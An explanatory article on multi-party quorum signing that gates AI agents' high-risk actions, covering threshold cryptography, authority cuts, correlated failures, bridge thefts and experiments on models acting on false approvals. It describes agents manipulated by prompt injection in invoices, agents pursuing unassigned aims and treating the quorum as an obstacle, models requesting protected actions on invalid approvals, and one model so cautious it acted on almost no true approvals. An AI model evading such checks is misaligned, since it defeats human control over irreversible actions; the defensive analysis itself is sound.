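# Quorum, Delegation and Scope Attacks on Multi-Party Signing of AI Actions

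## How several signatures authorize an AI agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that requests or takes actions through tools, such as paying an invoice, changing a server, or driving a robot. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, and an organisation may not want an agent to take them on its own authority. It can instead require several parties to sign before the action goes ahead. Banks have long required two people to approve a large transfer, and armies two people to launch a nuclear weapon. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes applying this two-person rule to agents. Here the signatures are digital and a program counts them, which allows kinds of cheating that are not possible with a paper form.

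Multi-party signing for AI agents is very new. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers have used the same mechanisms for years to protect those funds, so most of what anyone knows about how these schemes fail comes from their experience.

Suppose a company has a purchasing agent and three finance officers, and the agent asks to pay a supplier 40,000 euros. The company's signing policy (the rule that fixes who may sign, how many must, for which actions and for how long) authorizes the payment once any two of the three officers have signed. This requirement is called a quorum, written 2-of-3. One of the officers has also delegated some of her authority to her own assistant agent, which may make payments of up to 5,000 euros each for a week. The assistant can buy office chairs without asking her, but it can't sign for the 40,000-euro payment.

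### What a digital signature proves

Each signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one to share. To sign a document, software usually runs it through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short digest, and then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the document, the signature and the public key can check that they match, and nobody can feasibly make a matching signature without the private key. If someone changes 40,000 to 41,000 in the document, the digest changes and the check fails. The web page *Digital Signatures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two resulting assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since.

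Verifying a signature shows which key produced it, but the verifier needs separate evidence of who owns that key, such as a certificate from an authority it trusts. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) points out that anyone could generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. The standard leaves the time of signing to another publication, and it warns that conforming to it does not make the whole system secure. A signature also does not record what the signer saw or whether the signer was a person.

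### From request to payment

The purchasing agent's request starts as a structured message with a recipient account, an amount, a currency and an invoice number. Software outside the agent rewrites it in one canonical form, because two programs may write the same payment with the fields in different orders, which would produce different digests. The digest of the canonical form is the action hash. The officers will sign this hash together with an expiry time and a nonce, a value that the system accepts only once.

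Next, a web page or an app shows each officer the payment's recipient and amount. An officer who agrees confirms with a fingerprint or a PIN on her phone. The phone holds her private key, often as a passkey, which many websites now accept in place of a password. The passkey signs the data it receives but doesn't display it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that the user sees whatever the page shows, and the signature can't correct false details on the page.

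The signatures then go to the verifier, the component between the approvals and the bank connection. It checks each signature against the public key on file for that officer. It also checks that both signatures cover the same action hash, that they come from two different people on the list, and that neither has expired or been used before. It must read the list and the policy from a place where the agent can't write. If every check passes, the verifier releases the payment, which must be the one with that hash. The reference design of Kodathala and colleagues stores the canonical request and, after approval, executes only the stored copy. They classify approval failures by whether they occur in what the human sees, what the device signs, or what the system executes.

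A payment by the assistant agent takes fewer steps because the officer has signed once, in advance. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for giving agents credentials much like passkeys, the person signs a mandate that identifies the agent's key, the permitted actions, an expiry date and whether the agent may delegate that authority. The agent signs each action with its own key, and the verifier checks the action against the mandate.

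### Three kinds of joint signing

Two officers can sign jointly in more than one way, and the choice decides what the record shows afterwards. With a multisignature each officer has a key of her own and makes a complete signature, and the verifier counts. The work grows with the number of signers: *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots under the control of language models, puts the cost at about r checks for r signatures. (It adds that the wait for human supervisors to respond may take longer than any of the cryptography.)

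A threshold signature starts from one key for the whole group, and each officer holds only a share of it. The arithmetic behind the shares, known as Shamir's secret sharing, fits in a few lines. Call the key s, pick a random number a, and give the three officers the values at 1, 2 and 3 of the line

f(x) = s + a·x

with every calculation done modulo a large prime. One value reveals nothing about s, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Two values fix the line, so officers 1 and 2 can compute s = 2·f(1) − f(2). For a quorum of m the line becomes a polynomial of degree m − 1, and the share of officer i enters the sum with a weight λᵢ, the product of j/(j − i) over all the other participants j.

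Joint custody protects a secret s only until two officers combine their shares. The computer that recovers s can then use it for this payment and any other.

A threshold signature lets officers sign jointly without ever bringing their key shares together. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such scheme. In the first round, each officer's device commits to fresh random numbers. The commitments, the group's public key and the message together determine a challenge number c. In the second round, each device returns a signature share, zᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ·c·f(i), where rᵢ comes from its own random numbers. The signature shares add up to r + c·s, where r is the sum of the rᵢ. This has the same form as a signature by someone who holds the whole key s, although no device ever computes s.

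An ordinary FROST threshold signature looks to the verifier like the work of a single signer, so the verifier can't tell whether officers 1 and 2 signed or officers 2 and 3. A company that wants to know has to keep a log and trust it. IPTF, a group that publishes designs for institutions on the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a bank that moves a tokenized bond under a 2-of-3 policy across compliance, operations and treasury, with a separate audit log recording which members signed. Some other threshold schemes do identify the signers. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes accountable schemes, whose signatures reveal every signer, from private ones, whose signatures reveal nothing about them. Joint custody has the same limitation as ordinary FROST, while a multisignature itself shows who signed.

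None of the three methods shows that a human reviewed the payment. In IPTF's example, the compliance desk clicks in a dashboard, and two computers acting as signing nodes produce the signature. Schrock writes that in joint custody, rebuilding a secret from its shares "proves only that enough shares were combined", and he forbids anyone to advertise it as human authorization under his protocol. A multisignature from two phones is better evidence, but it establishes only that somebody unlocked both phones.

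### Deployed systems and paper designs

Approval steps are already common. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on approval at run time. Usually, this means that someone clicks a button. They also audited ten agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent and its tools) and found none that produces an approval record a third party could verify. Joint signing is much rarer, and the products that offer it are mainly wallets, the software that holds cryptocurrency keys.

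*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that whoever holds a private key controls the assets outright and that nobody can reverse a final transaction. Custodians therefore had a strong reason to split keys long before agents arrived, so it makes sense that wallets used multi-party signing first. Privy, which sells wallet infrastructure, has what it calls an advanced feature that lets customers require m-of-n keys or users to sign requests on a wallet or its policies. The keys may all sit on servers, in which case a quorum can be met without any person taking part. Cobo, a custody company, has launched a wallet in which the user, the agent and Cobo's own infrastructure take part in signing. Cobo claims a mathematical guarantee that a compromised agent cannot produce a valid signature on its own. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it covers only an agent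 acting alone.

Other wallet products do not require a quorum. MetaMask's guidance for agent wallets on servers recommends spending limits, lists of permitted recipients and a second confirmation by a human for unusual activity. *Guardian*, by contrast, proposes a 2-of-3 wallet in which the agent, a policy enforcer and a human overseer each hold one key share, and any two can sign. The agent and the policy enforcer can therefore move money without the human, presumably because the wallet is meant to work unattended.

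In payments, a transaction can carry several signatures without any quorum. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines four protocols: x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol, for payments inside web requests; the Agentic Commerce Protocol, for checkout; and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for signed mandates. Under AP2, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes it, the merchant signs the contents of the checkout, and then the mandates that authorize purchase and payment are signed with either the user's credential or a key belonging to the agent's provider. The merchant's signature confirms the goods and the price, but only the party that signs the mandates authorizes the user's spending.

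*Quantifying Trust* (2026) does propose a quorum for payments, though a lopsided one. Where an assistant agent acts for a person, it releases the money if

A ∧ (U ∨ H)

where A stands for the agent's signature, U for an underwriter's and H for the human's. The agent has to sign in every case. The human never does, as long as the underwriter agrees.

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) considers new robot software that the manufacturer, the customer and the regulator, who have no reason to trust one another, must all approve before anyone installs it. Qin and colleagues chose a multisignature over FROST because they judged that FROST's interactive protocol is not yet worth the trouble here. The overhead is modest. The signature file grows from 457 to 1,200 bytes with three signers, and checking a batch takes about two and a half times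 as long. In 15,000 simulated attacks on the prototype, detection rates were identical under single signatures, 2-of-3 and 3-of-3, as Qin and colleagues had predicted. The five types of attack included unknown publishers, altered files and forged signatures, which a single-signature check already stops. The tests did not include a stolen key from a trusted publisher, the one case in which a second signature would help.

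The last use, authorizing the restart of an agent that a monitor halted because its behaviour drifted, is the most specific to AI. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026), the system records the evidence, a registered person adds a decision (resume, refuse or recalibrate), and that person's signature covers both. In the k-of-n version, k different people sign the same evidence and decision. With two signatures required, the verifier rejected all 2,000 attempts to restart with one captured key, which is reassuring about the code. In the experiment on halts, however, a software rule replaced the human and decided based on the measured drift, so the results don't show whether a tired engineer would read the evidence.

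*HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human delegated what to an agent, lists m-of-n human authorization as a planned extension for its next version. Schrock's proposal is an individual draft, and the reference code comes from a single team.

### The adversaries

Much of cryptography deals with outsiders, attackers who hold no officer's key. They may send a false invoice, steal a phone, intercept messages between the officers and the verifier, or present an old approval again.

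A dishonest signer is harder to guard against, because her signature is genuine. Suppose one of the three officers has an arrangement with the supplier. Her key works and her name is on the list. According to Fernandez, a single signature can't defend against a captured or malicious signing key, and this is the simplest reason to require two.

An attacker can use the purchasing agent itself, which holds no officer's key but writes the payment request. If the agent reads an invoice that contains hidden instructions (prompt injection), it may request payment to a new account and give a reasonable-sounding explanation for the change.

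An agent may also act without an attacker's influence. It might misread its task or pursue an aim that nobody gave it, and treat the quorum as an obstacle to finishing the job. A verifier can hardly tell such an agent from one that an attacker has manipulated. Kodathala and colleagues simply assume that the agent chooses every action and every word of explanation, and that it may flood the approvers with requests, split one payment into pieces or reuse an approval it has seen. The difference matters more for prevention, because a filter against malicious invoices does not stop an agent that goes wrong without one. These adversaries can also combine, for instance when an outsider bribes one officer and manipulates the agent.

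### The security argument

The case for requiring several signatures rests on seven premises.

1. *The signers are independent.* Whoever steals one officer's key, or deceives or bribes her, has not thereby gained a second officer.
2. *Signatures cannot be forged.* Nobody without the necessary keys or key shares can produce a signature that the verifier accepts.
3. *No path avoids the check.* Every way of moving the company's money passes through the verifier.
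4. *Signers know what they sign.* Both officers have seen the true recipient and amount, and understood them.
5. *Delegated rights never grow.* The assistant agent can't turn its 5,000 euros into more, and can't hand on more than it has.
6. *The signature covers the action executed.* The payment that leaves the account is the one that the officers signed, down to the account number.
7. *The approval is still current.* It has not expired, neither officer has withdrawn it, and nobody has used it before.

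Suppose the 40,000 euros have left the account. Every payment must pass the check, so the verifier had two valid signatures. Nobody can forge them, so they came from officers' keys or from someone acting under a delegated right, and the assistant's limit rules out a delegate. The signatures covered this exact payment and were still current. Both officers knew what they were signing and were independent of each other. An attacker must therefore corrupt two people to push through a bad payment, so the authority cut, the smallest number of signers whose compromise is enough for a valid approval, is two. The money can still go to the wrong place if both officers are crooked or both make an honest mistake.

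The argument needs all seven premises. If the bank's web portal accepts payments directly, an outsider with the password needs no officer's signature, however strong the cryptography. Cryptography mainly supports the premise about forgery, with some help for the one about the action executed. The others depend on software, on lists that someone has to maintain, and on people. The robot prototype of Qin and colleagues is a small example of the dependence on software. With single signatures, it refused every forged and every altered package in 1,000 attempts each. But it accepted genuinely signed, outdated software in 34 of 1,000 attempts, because the code that compares version numbers mishandled stray spaces and pre-release suffixes.

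## What a satisfied quorum proves

Under a 2-of-3 policy, two dishonest finance officers can approve a bad payment, but one alone can't. Real signing policies often include nested teams, optional signers and emergency keys, which may let an attacker succeed by corrupting far fewer people than the policy seems to require.

### Counting the signers an attacker needs

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, calculate the authority cut κ of an action x by listing every set of signers Q that the policy accepts for it and taking the size of the smallest:

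κ(x) = min |Q|

Under 2-of-3, the smallest accepted sets are the three pairs of officers, so the cut is two. The calculation assumes that each signer controls only her own key, that honest signers don't sign false claims without support, and that the verifier can't look up the truth for itself. If one person controls two of the keys, the calculation overstates the cut.

Privy's *Overview* describes quorums nested one level deep, where an inner quorum that reaches its threshold counts as one approval in the outer quorum. Suppose a company has three departments of three people each. A department approves when two of its members sign, and the company approves when two departments do. An attacker needs two people in each of two departments, so the cut is four. In general, the two minimum sizes multiply if every member of the outer quorum is a separate copy of the same inner quorum. *The Load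 and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Malkhi, Reiter and Wool, 2019) gives this rule for groups of computer servers.

The copies must not share members. Someone who sits in two departments may count in both, and then three people are enough. The rule also fails when the outer quorum mixes teams with individuals. If any two of the security team, the finance chief and the chief executive can approve, the two chiefs can approve without the security team, however many signatures that team needs internally.

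The smallest sets of signers that satisfy the payment rule in *Quantifying Trust* are {agent, underwriter} and {agent, human}, so the cut is two. But the agent is in both, so an attacker who has manipulated it needs only one more signer to complete the release signatures.

*Quantifying Trust* adds a second condition, that the human must have paid the premium for the underwriter's cover or signed an acceptance of the full risk. This stops the agent and the underwriter from releasing the money by themselves, but the agent and the human still can, so the cut remains two. When a human makes the request directly, with no assistant agent, the human alone can meet both conditions and the cut is one.

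Suppose, finally, that a company has a 3-of-5 quorum and also keeps a recovery key that can approve alone, in case people lose their phones. The smallest accepted set now contains only the recovery key, so the cut is one, and a thief who finds that key doesn't need approval from any of the five officers. Emergency powers are common. *Encoding your org chart in policy with nested key quorums* (Soon, 2026) gives the example of a contract upgrade that a product lead and an engineering lead must both sign, "while a separate quorum retains emergency authority". If the emergency quorum can approve the same upgrade, the calculation should include its smallest accepted set too.

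### Signers who can block

Raising the threshold makes a payment harder to push through and easier to block. An m-of-n quorum needs m signers to approve a payment, and n − m + 1 missing or hostile signers are enough to block it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1. With three officers, a 2-of-3 quorum takes two to approve and two to block, while a 3-of-3 quorum takes three to approve and one to block. No flat threshold lets three officers require three to approve and two to block.

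For other policies, the blocking number is the size of the smallest set that has a member in every accepted set. Malkhi and colleagues call such a set a transversal, and its minimum size multiplies under nesting just as the cut does. (They require any two quorums to overlap, which keeps copies of data consistent. Signing policies often don't: under 2-of-5, two separate pairs of officers could approve contradictory actions.)

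| Signing policy | Authority cut | Fewest signers who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2-of-3 departments, each 2-of-3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent, plus underwriter or human (release signatures only) | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3-of-5, or the recovery key alone | 1 | 4 |

The recovery key raises the blocking number from three to four, which is why companies want one. The nested quorum is weaker than a flat 5-of-9 with the same nine people on both measures. Its advantage is that only 27 of the 126 possible groups of four people would work for an attacker.

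Suppose each officer is unreachable one day in ten, independently of the others. A 2-of-3 quorum then fails on 2.8% of days and a 3-of-3 quorum on 27.1%. The nested quorum fails on about 0.2% of days, found by repeating the 2-of-3 calculation with 2.8% as each department's failure rate.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key for decrypting its 2025 election result among three trustees and required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. According to the association's statement, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), one trustee irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could recover the result. The association decided to repeat the election with a 2-of-3 threshold, which gives up the protection against two colluding trustees. These keys were for decryption, but the same threshold arithmetic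 applies to signing.

A threshold signature can stall with fewer hostile signers than the formula suggests. In FROST, a particular group of m signers has to complete each attempt together, and if one of them goes silent or sends an invalid response, the attempt fails and they must start again. *ROAST*, by Ruffing, Jin and Nick, describes a fix for automated signers. A coordinator keeps a list of free signers and starts a new attempt whenever the list reaches m. A signer returns to the list only after answering correctly, so each disruptive signer can hold up at most one attempt. With 7-of-13 and six disruptive signers, at most six attempts get stuck, so one of the first seven succeeds. In the paper's tests with 67-of-100, the honest signers finished within a few seconds although the other 33 tried to block them. Blocking them permanently would take 34 disruptive signers, as the formula predicts.

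### The checks in EP-QUORUM

These numbers assume a verifier that counts correctly. Schrock's EP-QUORUM, a proposed two-person rule for agents, requires ten checks to succeed before the verifier treats a quorum as satisfied. Anything malformed or unrecognized counts as a failure.

1. The policy is well formed. It names a known mode, requires at least one signature and lists at least one eligible approver. In threshold mode, any m listed approvers will do. In ordered mode, they must follow the order of the list.
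2. Every signature is valid under the approver's public key, and the device reports that it verified its user.
3. Every signature covers the hash of the action in question.
4. Every approver is on the list for this action, in the role in which she signed.
5. The approvers are different people, and none of them initiated the request. A policy can switch off the requirement for different people, but it applies by default.
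6. The keys are different as well, which catches one phone enrolled under two names.
7. There are enough signatures.
8. In ordered mode, the approvers match the order of the list and the stated signing times increase.
9. If the policy demands a chain, each approver after the first has also signed a digest of the complete approval before hers.
10. Every stated signing time falls within a set window after the first, 15 minutes by default.

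The verifier must not take the policy or the approvers' keys from whoever delivers the signatures, because an attacker could then supply a policy that requires only her own signature. Each approver also signs a hash of the governing policy, so nobody can collect signatures under one version and use them under another.

The mode changes the blocking number. An ordered 2-of-3 quorum needs the first two people on the list, and the third is optional and can't stand in for either of them. The cut is still two, but the absence of either of the first two officers blocks everything. A company that wants both a fixed order and cover for holidays would need another arrangement.

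Check 2 also lets a hostile signer block a legitimate approval, because one invalid signature fails the whole quorum even if enough others are valid. Schrock therefore requires the server that collects the signatures to check each one as it arrives and reject any that are invalid. The component that executes the action then repeats all the checks rather than relying on the server.

Privy's signing guide for its wallets lists fewer checks: there must be enough signatures, all valid for the request and all from keys in the wallet's quorum. This counts keys, whereas Schrock wants to count people, which requires the directory of approvers. Even his checks compare only names and keys, so they can't detect one person enrolled twice with two phones.

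One company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., wrote EP-QUORUM and published the current version as an Internet-Draft on 6 September 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, hosts such drafts but has not endorsed this one. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write a draft, and drafts have no formal status.

The core test suite has two cases that a verifier must accept and nine that it must reject. Three verifiers in different programming languages have to agree on all of them, but because they come from the same team, Schrock counts their agreement only as a consistency check. The chain in check 9 replaces a construction that did not prove what earlier versions of the draft claimed. Schrock claims no formal proof of the new chain, and he says an earlier formal analysis, which covered only a fixed 2-of-2 case,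 doesn't carry over to it.

Schrock calls passing the checks evidence of approval. He leaves it to the organisation relying on that approval to decide whether to proceed and to check that nobody has used the approval before. He forbids implementers to claim that collusion cannot defeat a quorum.

### How agents respond to approvals

Zhu and colleagues tested what language models do when they receive a claim that someone has approved an action. Each task came in two versions. In one example, a manager's approval of an expense is on record in the first version and missing in the second. The model never sees the record and receives the message "the expense is approved" in both versions. It can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Because the two versions look identical to the model, no model could reliably tell them apart, and the pairs measure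 how much a model relies on the claim.

One experiment gave four models invalid proofs of approval. In 240 cases per model, the claim was also false. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of these cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in none. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super requested it in 52.1% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. None of the requested actions were executed.

That zero was certain in advance, because every request had to pass through the gate in front of the tool, which ran a fixed check that rejects invalid proofs by construction. The request rates are more informative. With Nemotron and Llama, only the gate prevented the action in more than half of the cases. A system that relied on the model to recognize a bad approval would have acted on it in those cases.

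Part of the reason is that a model can only react to what it reads. It may detect an old date or a wrong name, but not that a signature fails a mathematical check. When Zhu and colleagues varied the defect in ten ways, only reusing an outdated proof had a large effect in at least three models. It lowered the request rate by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but by only 3.3 for Llama. After the gate refused 257 requests, the models received a correct and current record and chose the safe step every time. The record contained the answer by then, so this shows that they can use a correction.

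Labels about a claim's source did not reliably help the models judge it either. In an experiment with 24 tasks, attaching an authenticated delegation of authority to a claim made Claude and Nemotron choose the protected action more often, by 33 to 42 points when the claim was false and by similar amounts when it was true, so they trusted the claim more without getting better at judging it. In another experiment, showing a verified identity left Claude at 0% and Llama at 98.3% on false claims, while Nemotron fell from 50% to 0%. But Nemotron rose to 83.3% when the message carried metadata meant to be irrelevant, so its response to the identity label is hard to interpret.

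The route a message took through other agents mattered little as long as the final text stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons met the criterion of an effect of at least 10 points. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, 10 of 27 comparisons met it, but no effect recurred in three models.

### Behaviour below and at the cut

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of compromised signers. Claude never requested the action on a false claim when too few signers were compromised to build a valid proof. When enough were compromised, it did so in 40.0% of cases under a single-signer policy, 33.3% when two particular signers both had to sign, and only 3.3% under 2-of-3, although the last two policies have the same cut. Nemotron requested the action in 40 to 50% of false cases even with no signer compromised, when nobody could have produced a valid proof. The cut therefore shows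 what an attacker can prove to the verifier, but very little about what an agent will request.

Under 2-of-3, Claude was so cautious that it acted on only 0.8% of the true approvals. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would be safe mainly because it made almost no payments.

In the experiment designed to test the cut directly, across 80 tasks and 960 calls, Llama requested and executed none of the false actions when the compromised signers were below the cut and all of them at the cut. It also completed all the true actions. The pattern was the same under a single-signer policy, a policy with two required signers, and a 2-of-3 policy.

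This is weak evidence about models in general. In pilot runs, Claude and Nemotron produced output in the right format but failed a preset check on their behaviour. Zhu and colleagues excluded both models, though they acknowledge that the check could remove a model for being cautious. Testing only models that behave as expected will tend to produce the expected result. In another experiment, Llama requested the protected action on 98.3% of unsigned false claims, so its 0% rate below the cut does not show that it generally refuses to act on false claims. The result does show that, with enough compromised signers, a false claim gets through a gate that is working correctly.

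There is no usable test of the whole chain from message to signature to execution. Zhu and colleagues attempted one but discarded it because the agents that forwarded messages had produced malformed output that the first round of checks missed. All the tasks were synthetic, and the signers were simulated.

### A valid approval of a false claim

The gate in these experiments accepts a proof when its signatures cover this claim and this action, meet the time limits, and come from an accepted set of signers. It does not check whether the supplier delivered anything, and its time check does not detect whether the facts have changed. If two officers sign at nine o'clock that an invoice is unpaid, and a colleague pays it at ten through another account, the officers' approval can still be within its time limit at eleven.

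A satisfied quorum means that enough listed keys endorsed a claim about a particular action within the time allowed. The claim may still be false. If the signers lied, the authority cut gives the number who had to lie. But the cut assumes that honest signers never endorse a false claim without support, and people often do. If two honest officers believe a forged delivery note, the attacker gets a valid approval without corrupting either of them.

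More signatures help against forged documents only if the additional signers look at different evidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining authentication and authorization with an independent check of the facts, though they did not test this. For the 40,000-euro payment, software could compare the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record before requesting the officers' signatures. The approval would then also depend on those records, so the purchasing agent must not be able to edit them.

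## When several signers amount to one

A 2-of-3 policy has an authority cut of two only if controlling one officer brings an attacker no closer to controlling a second. The signatures can't show whether this is true. The verifier can confirm that two keys signed and, with a good directory, that the keys belong to two names, but the company wants the second officer to provide another chance to stop a bad payment.

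If an officer enrols both her work phone and her private phone, a verifier that counts only keys would count her twice. Two officers with one phone each can also amount to one signer if the same administrator can install software on both phones. Even if both officers are honest, a thief with the administrator's password can reach both keys. Two officers fail independently only if one's failure doesn't change the risk that the other fails. Officers at separate companies with no shared administrator come closer to this, though the same forged invoice could still fool them both.

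### The arithmetic of a common failure

Suppose that an attacker has a probability p = 0.05 of compromising each officer, independently of the others. Under 2-of-3 he needs exactly two officers or all three, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.00725

For 3-of-5 the same reasoning gives

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00116

which is about six times smaller. Now add a probability c = 0.01 of an event that compromises everyone at once, such as a malicious update to the signing app. If P is the probability for independent signers, the total becomes c + (1 − c)·P.

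| Policy | Independent signers | With a 0.01 chance of common failure |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.0226 | 0.0324 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.00725 | 0.0172 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00116 | 0.0111 |
| 5-of-9 | 0.00003 | 0.0100 |

Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 now cuts the risk by about a third instead of five sixths, and no number of signers can bring it below 0.01. (2-of-5 is worse than 2-of-3 in both columns, because it gives the attacker more people to try without making him compromise more of them.)

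Reliability engineers describe this kind of dependence with a beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. In the example, the probability that a compromised officer was compromised by the common event is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. Both inputs are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating the second. The thefts below show what such an event can look like.

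### The Ronin bridge

Ronin is a blockchain built for Axie Infinity, a game developed by Sky Mavis. Players moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum blockchain through a bridge, which held the deposits. Nine computers called validators monitored the bridge, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis chose five as the threshold because some validators lagged behind the chain or got stuck while synchronizing.

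In November 2021 the network had more users than it could easily serve. Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, which was connected with the game and ran another validator, to help distribute free transactions. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist that let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the list.

The attackers started with one employee. Ronin's postmortem, *Back to Building*, mentions only spear-phishing, meaning deceptive messages aimed at particular people. The Block's *How a fake job offer*, citing unnamed sources, reports that people posing as recruiters for a company that did not exist approached Sky Mavis staff. They took an engineer through several rounds of interviews, then sent a very generous offer as a PDF containing spyware. From there the attackers got into the company's systems and took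 over its four validators.

The attackers got the last signature they needed through a Sky Mavis server for fee-free transactions, because an old permission still let it obtain the DAO validator's signature. On 23 March 2022 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. The Hacker News (2022) put the loss at 540 million dollars. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and discovered the theft six days later, after a user failed to withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

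The nominal authority cut was five, but four validators belonged to one company, so an attacker needed only that company and one other signer. The forgotten permission reduced the number of organisations he had to break into from two to one. Ronin has given inconsistent accounts of whether he stole the DAO's private key or only obtained its signature, but the bridge would have released the money either way.

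Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause. That seems at best partly right, since another twenty validators inside Sky Mavis's network could have been compromised along with the first four. Sky Mavis first raised the threshold to eight of nine. The attacker's five signatures would have been three too few, but any two stalled validators could block the bridge, which is the problem that had led Sky Mavis to choose five. The company also moved its validators to new infrastructure, increased the total to 11 and aimed for 21 within three months. How much the larger total helps depends on who runs the new validators.

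In June 2022, three months after the Ronin theft, thieves took about 100 million dollars from the Horizon bridge of Harmony, another blockchain. The bridge had a 2-of-5 signing policy, so two compromised keys were enough.

### How many signers KelpDAO required

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and used a messaging system from the company LayerZero to move it between blockchains. On 18 April 2026 an attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about 292 million dollars. In LayerZero's system, services called decentralized verifier networks (DVNs) act as signers by attesting that a message from another blockchain is genuine. Each application chooses how many DVNs must attest.

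KelpDAO required an attestation from only one DVN. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, describes a "single-DVN setup". LayerZero's later incident report explains that the contract holding the tokens accepted a single attestation because the configuration did not require a second DVN. LayerZero ran the one DVN itself. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) also says that only one DVN was required. The theft is therefore not an example of a quorum whose members failed together, because there was only one member.

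The two companies' shares of the blame are less clear. LayerZero first stressed that KelpDAO had ignored its advice to use several DVNs. OpenZeppelin, which audits blockchain software, pointed out that single-DVN setups were common and appeared in default reference materials. In May, LayerZero conceded that it should not have let its DVN act as the sole verifier for high-value transactions, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). This concession makes LayerZero's account of the configuration more believable, because the account no longer served to put all the blame on KelpDAO.

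The way the attacker obtained the attestation does bear on independence. LayerZero's DVN learned what had happened on the other blockchain from several data servers, some internal and at least one belonging to an outside provider. The attacker altered two internal servers to give correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools and false ones to the DVN, then flooded the outside provider with traffic until the DVN had only the two corrupted servers left to rely on. The DVN then signed a valid attestation for a forged message.

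LayerZero argued that using several independent DVNs would have defeated the attack, as Bitcoinist's *LayerZero Breaks Silence On $290 Million KelpDAO Crypto Exploit* reports. That is plausible if the second DVN uses different data servers, since one that reads from the same servers would sign the same forgery. The existing DVN could also have refused to attest while its outside source was unreachable, though this would have interrupted service.

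### One person, two entries

A quorum can also count one signer twice if somebody enrolled her twice. Two of the ten checks in Schrock's EP-QUORUM address this, one by comparing approver names and the other by comparing public keys.

| What the directory contains | Duplicate-person check | Duplicate-key check |
|---|---|---|
| One name with two phones | Rejects | Passes |
| One phone under two names | Passes | Rejects |
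| One person under two names, each with its own phone | Passes | Passes |

No policy can switch off the duplicate-key check. The verifier decodes the keys to a standard form before comparing them, so one key written in two formats can't pass as two. Schrock relies on whoever maintains the directory of approvers to handle the person in the last row.

A signature scheme can't establish who holds each key, because it takes the directory matching keys to people as an input. If another officer signs a statement that a listed key belongs to Anna, the verifier needs to know whose key signed that statement. At some point a person has to check an identity document or hand over a phone face to face.

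To test his system for restarting halted agents, Fernandez replaced an officer's registered public key with an unrelated one and submitted 1,000 decisions that she had signed. The verifier rejected them all, and Fernandez takes this as evidence of protection against someone who substitutes a key in the registry. But he tested only the harmless case, in which nobody signs with the substituted key. Someone who registers his own key under the officer's name can sign as her, and the verifier will accept his signatures.

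Fernandez treats any change to the registry as a decision that needs a signature, and he recommends requiring several signatures for high-consequence decisions of that type. If a single administrator can add officers to the finance company's list, she can add two invented ones, sign for both and approve any payment alone. Changing the list should require at least as many independent people as approving the largest payment.

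### Language models as signers

Some designs let AI models approve actions. AskBaily, an online marketplace for home contractors, requires two out of three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) to agree before it signs a contract or releases a large sum from escrow. In *Multi-agent quorum*, AskBaily's founder, Jason, explains that each model has its own gateway and credentials, so a thief with one API key controls only one vote. But the software sends the same prompt to all three models, so an instruction hidden in a contract could reach all of them. The 47 tests he reports use stand-ins for the models, so they can't show whether the real ones make different mistakes.

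*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes the much stronger assumption that errors are independent even between runs of one model, provided that the random seeds differ. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) assumes nearly the opposite. Unless better evidence is available, it treats models of the same family as highly correlated, or even as always failing together.

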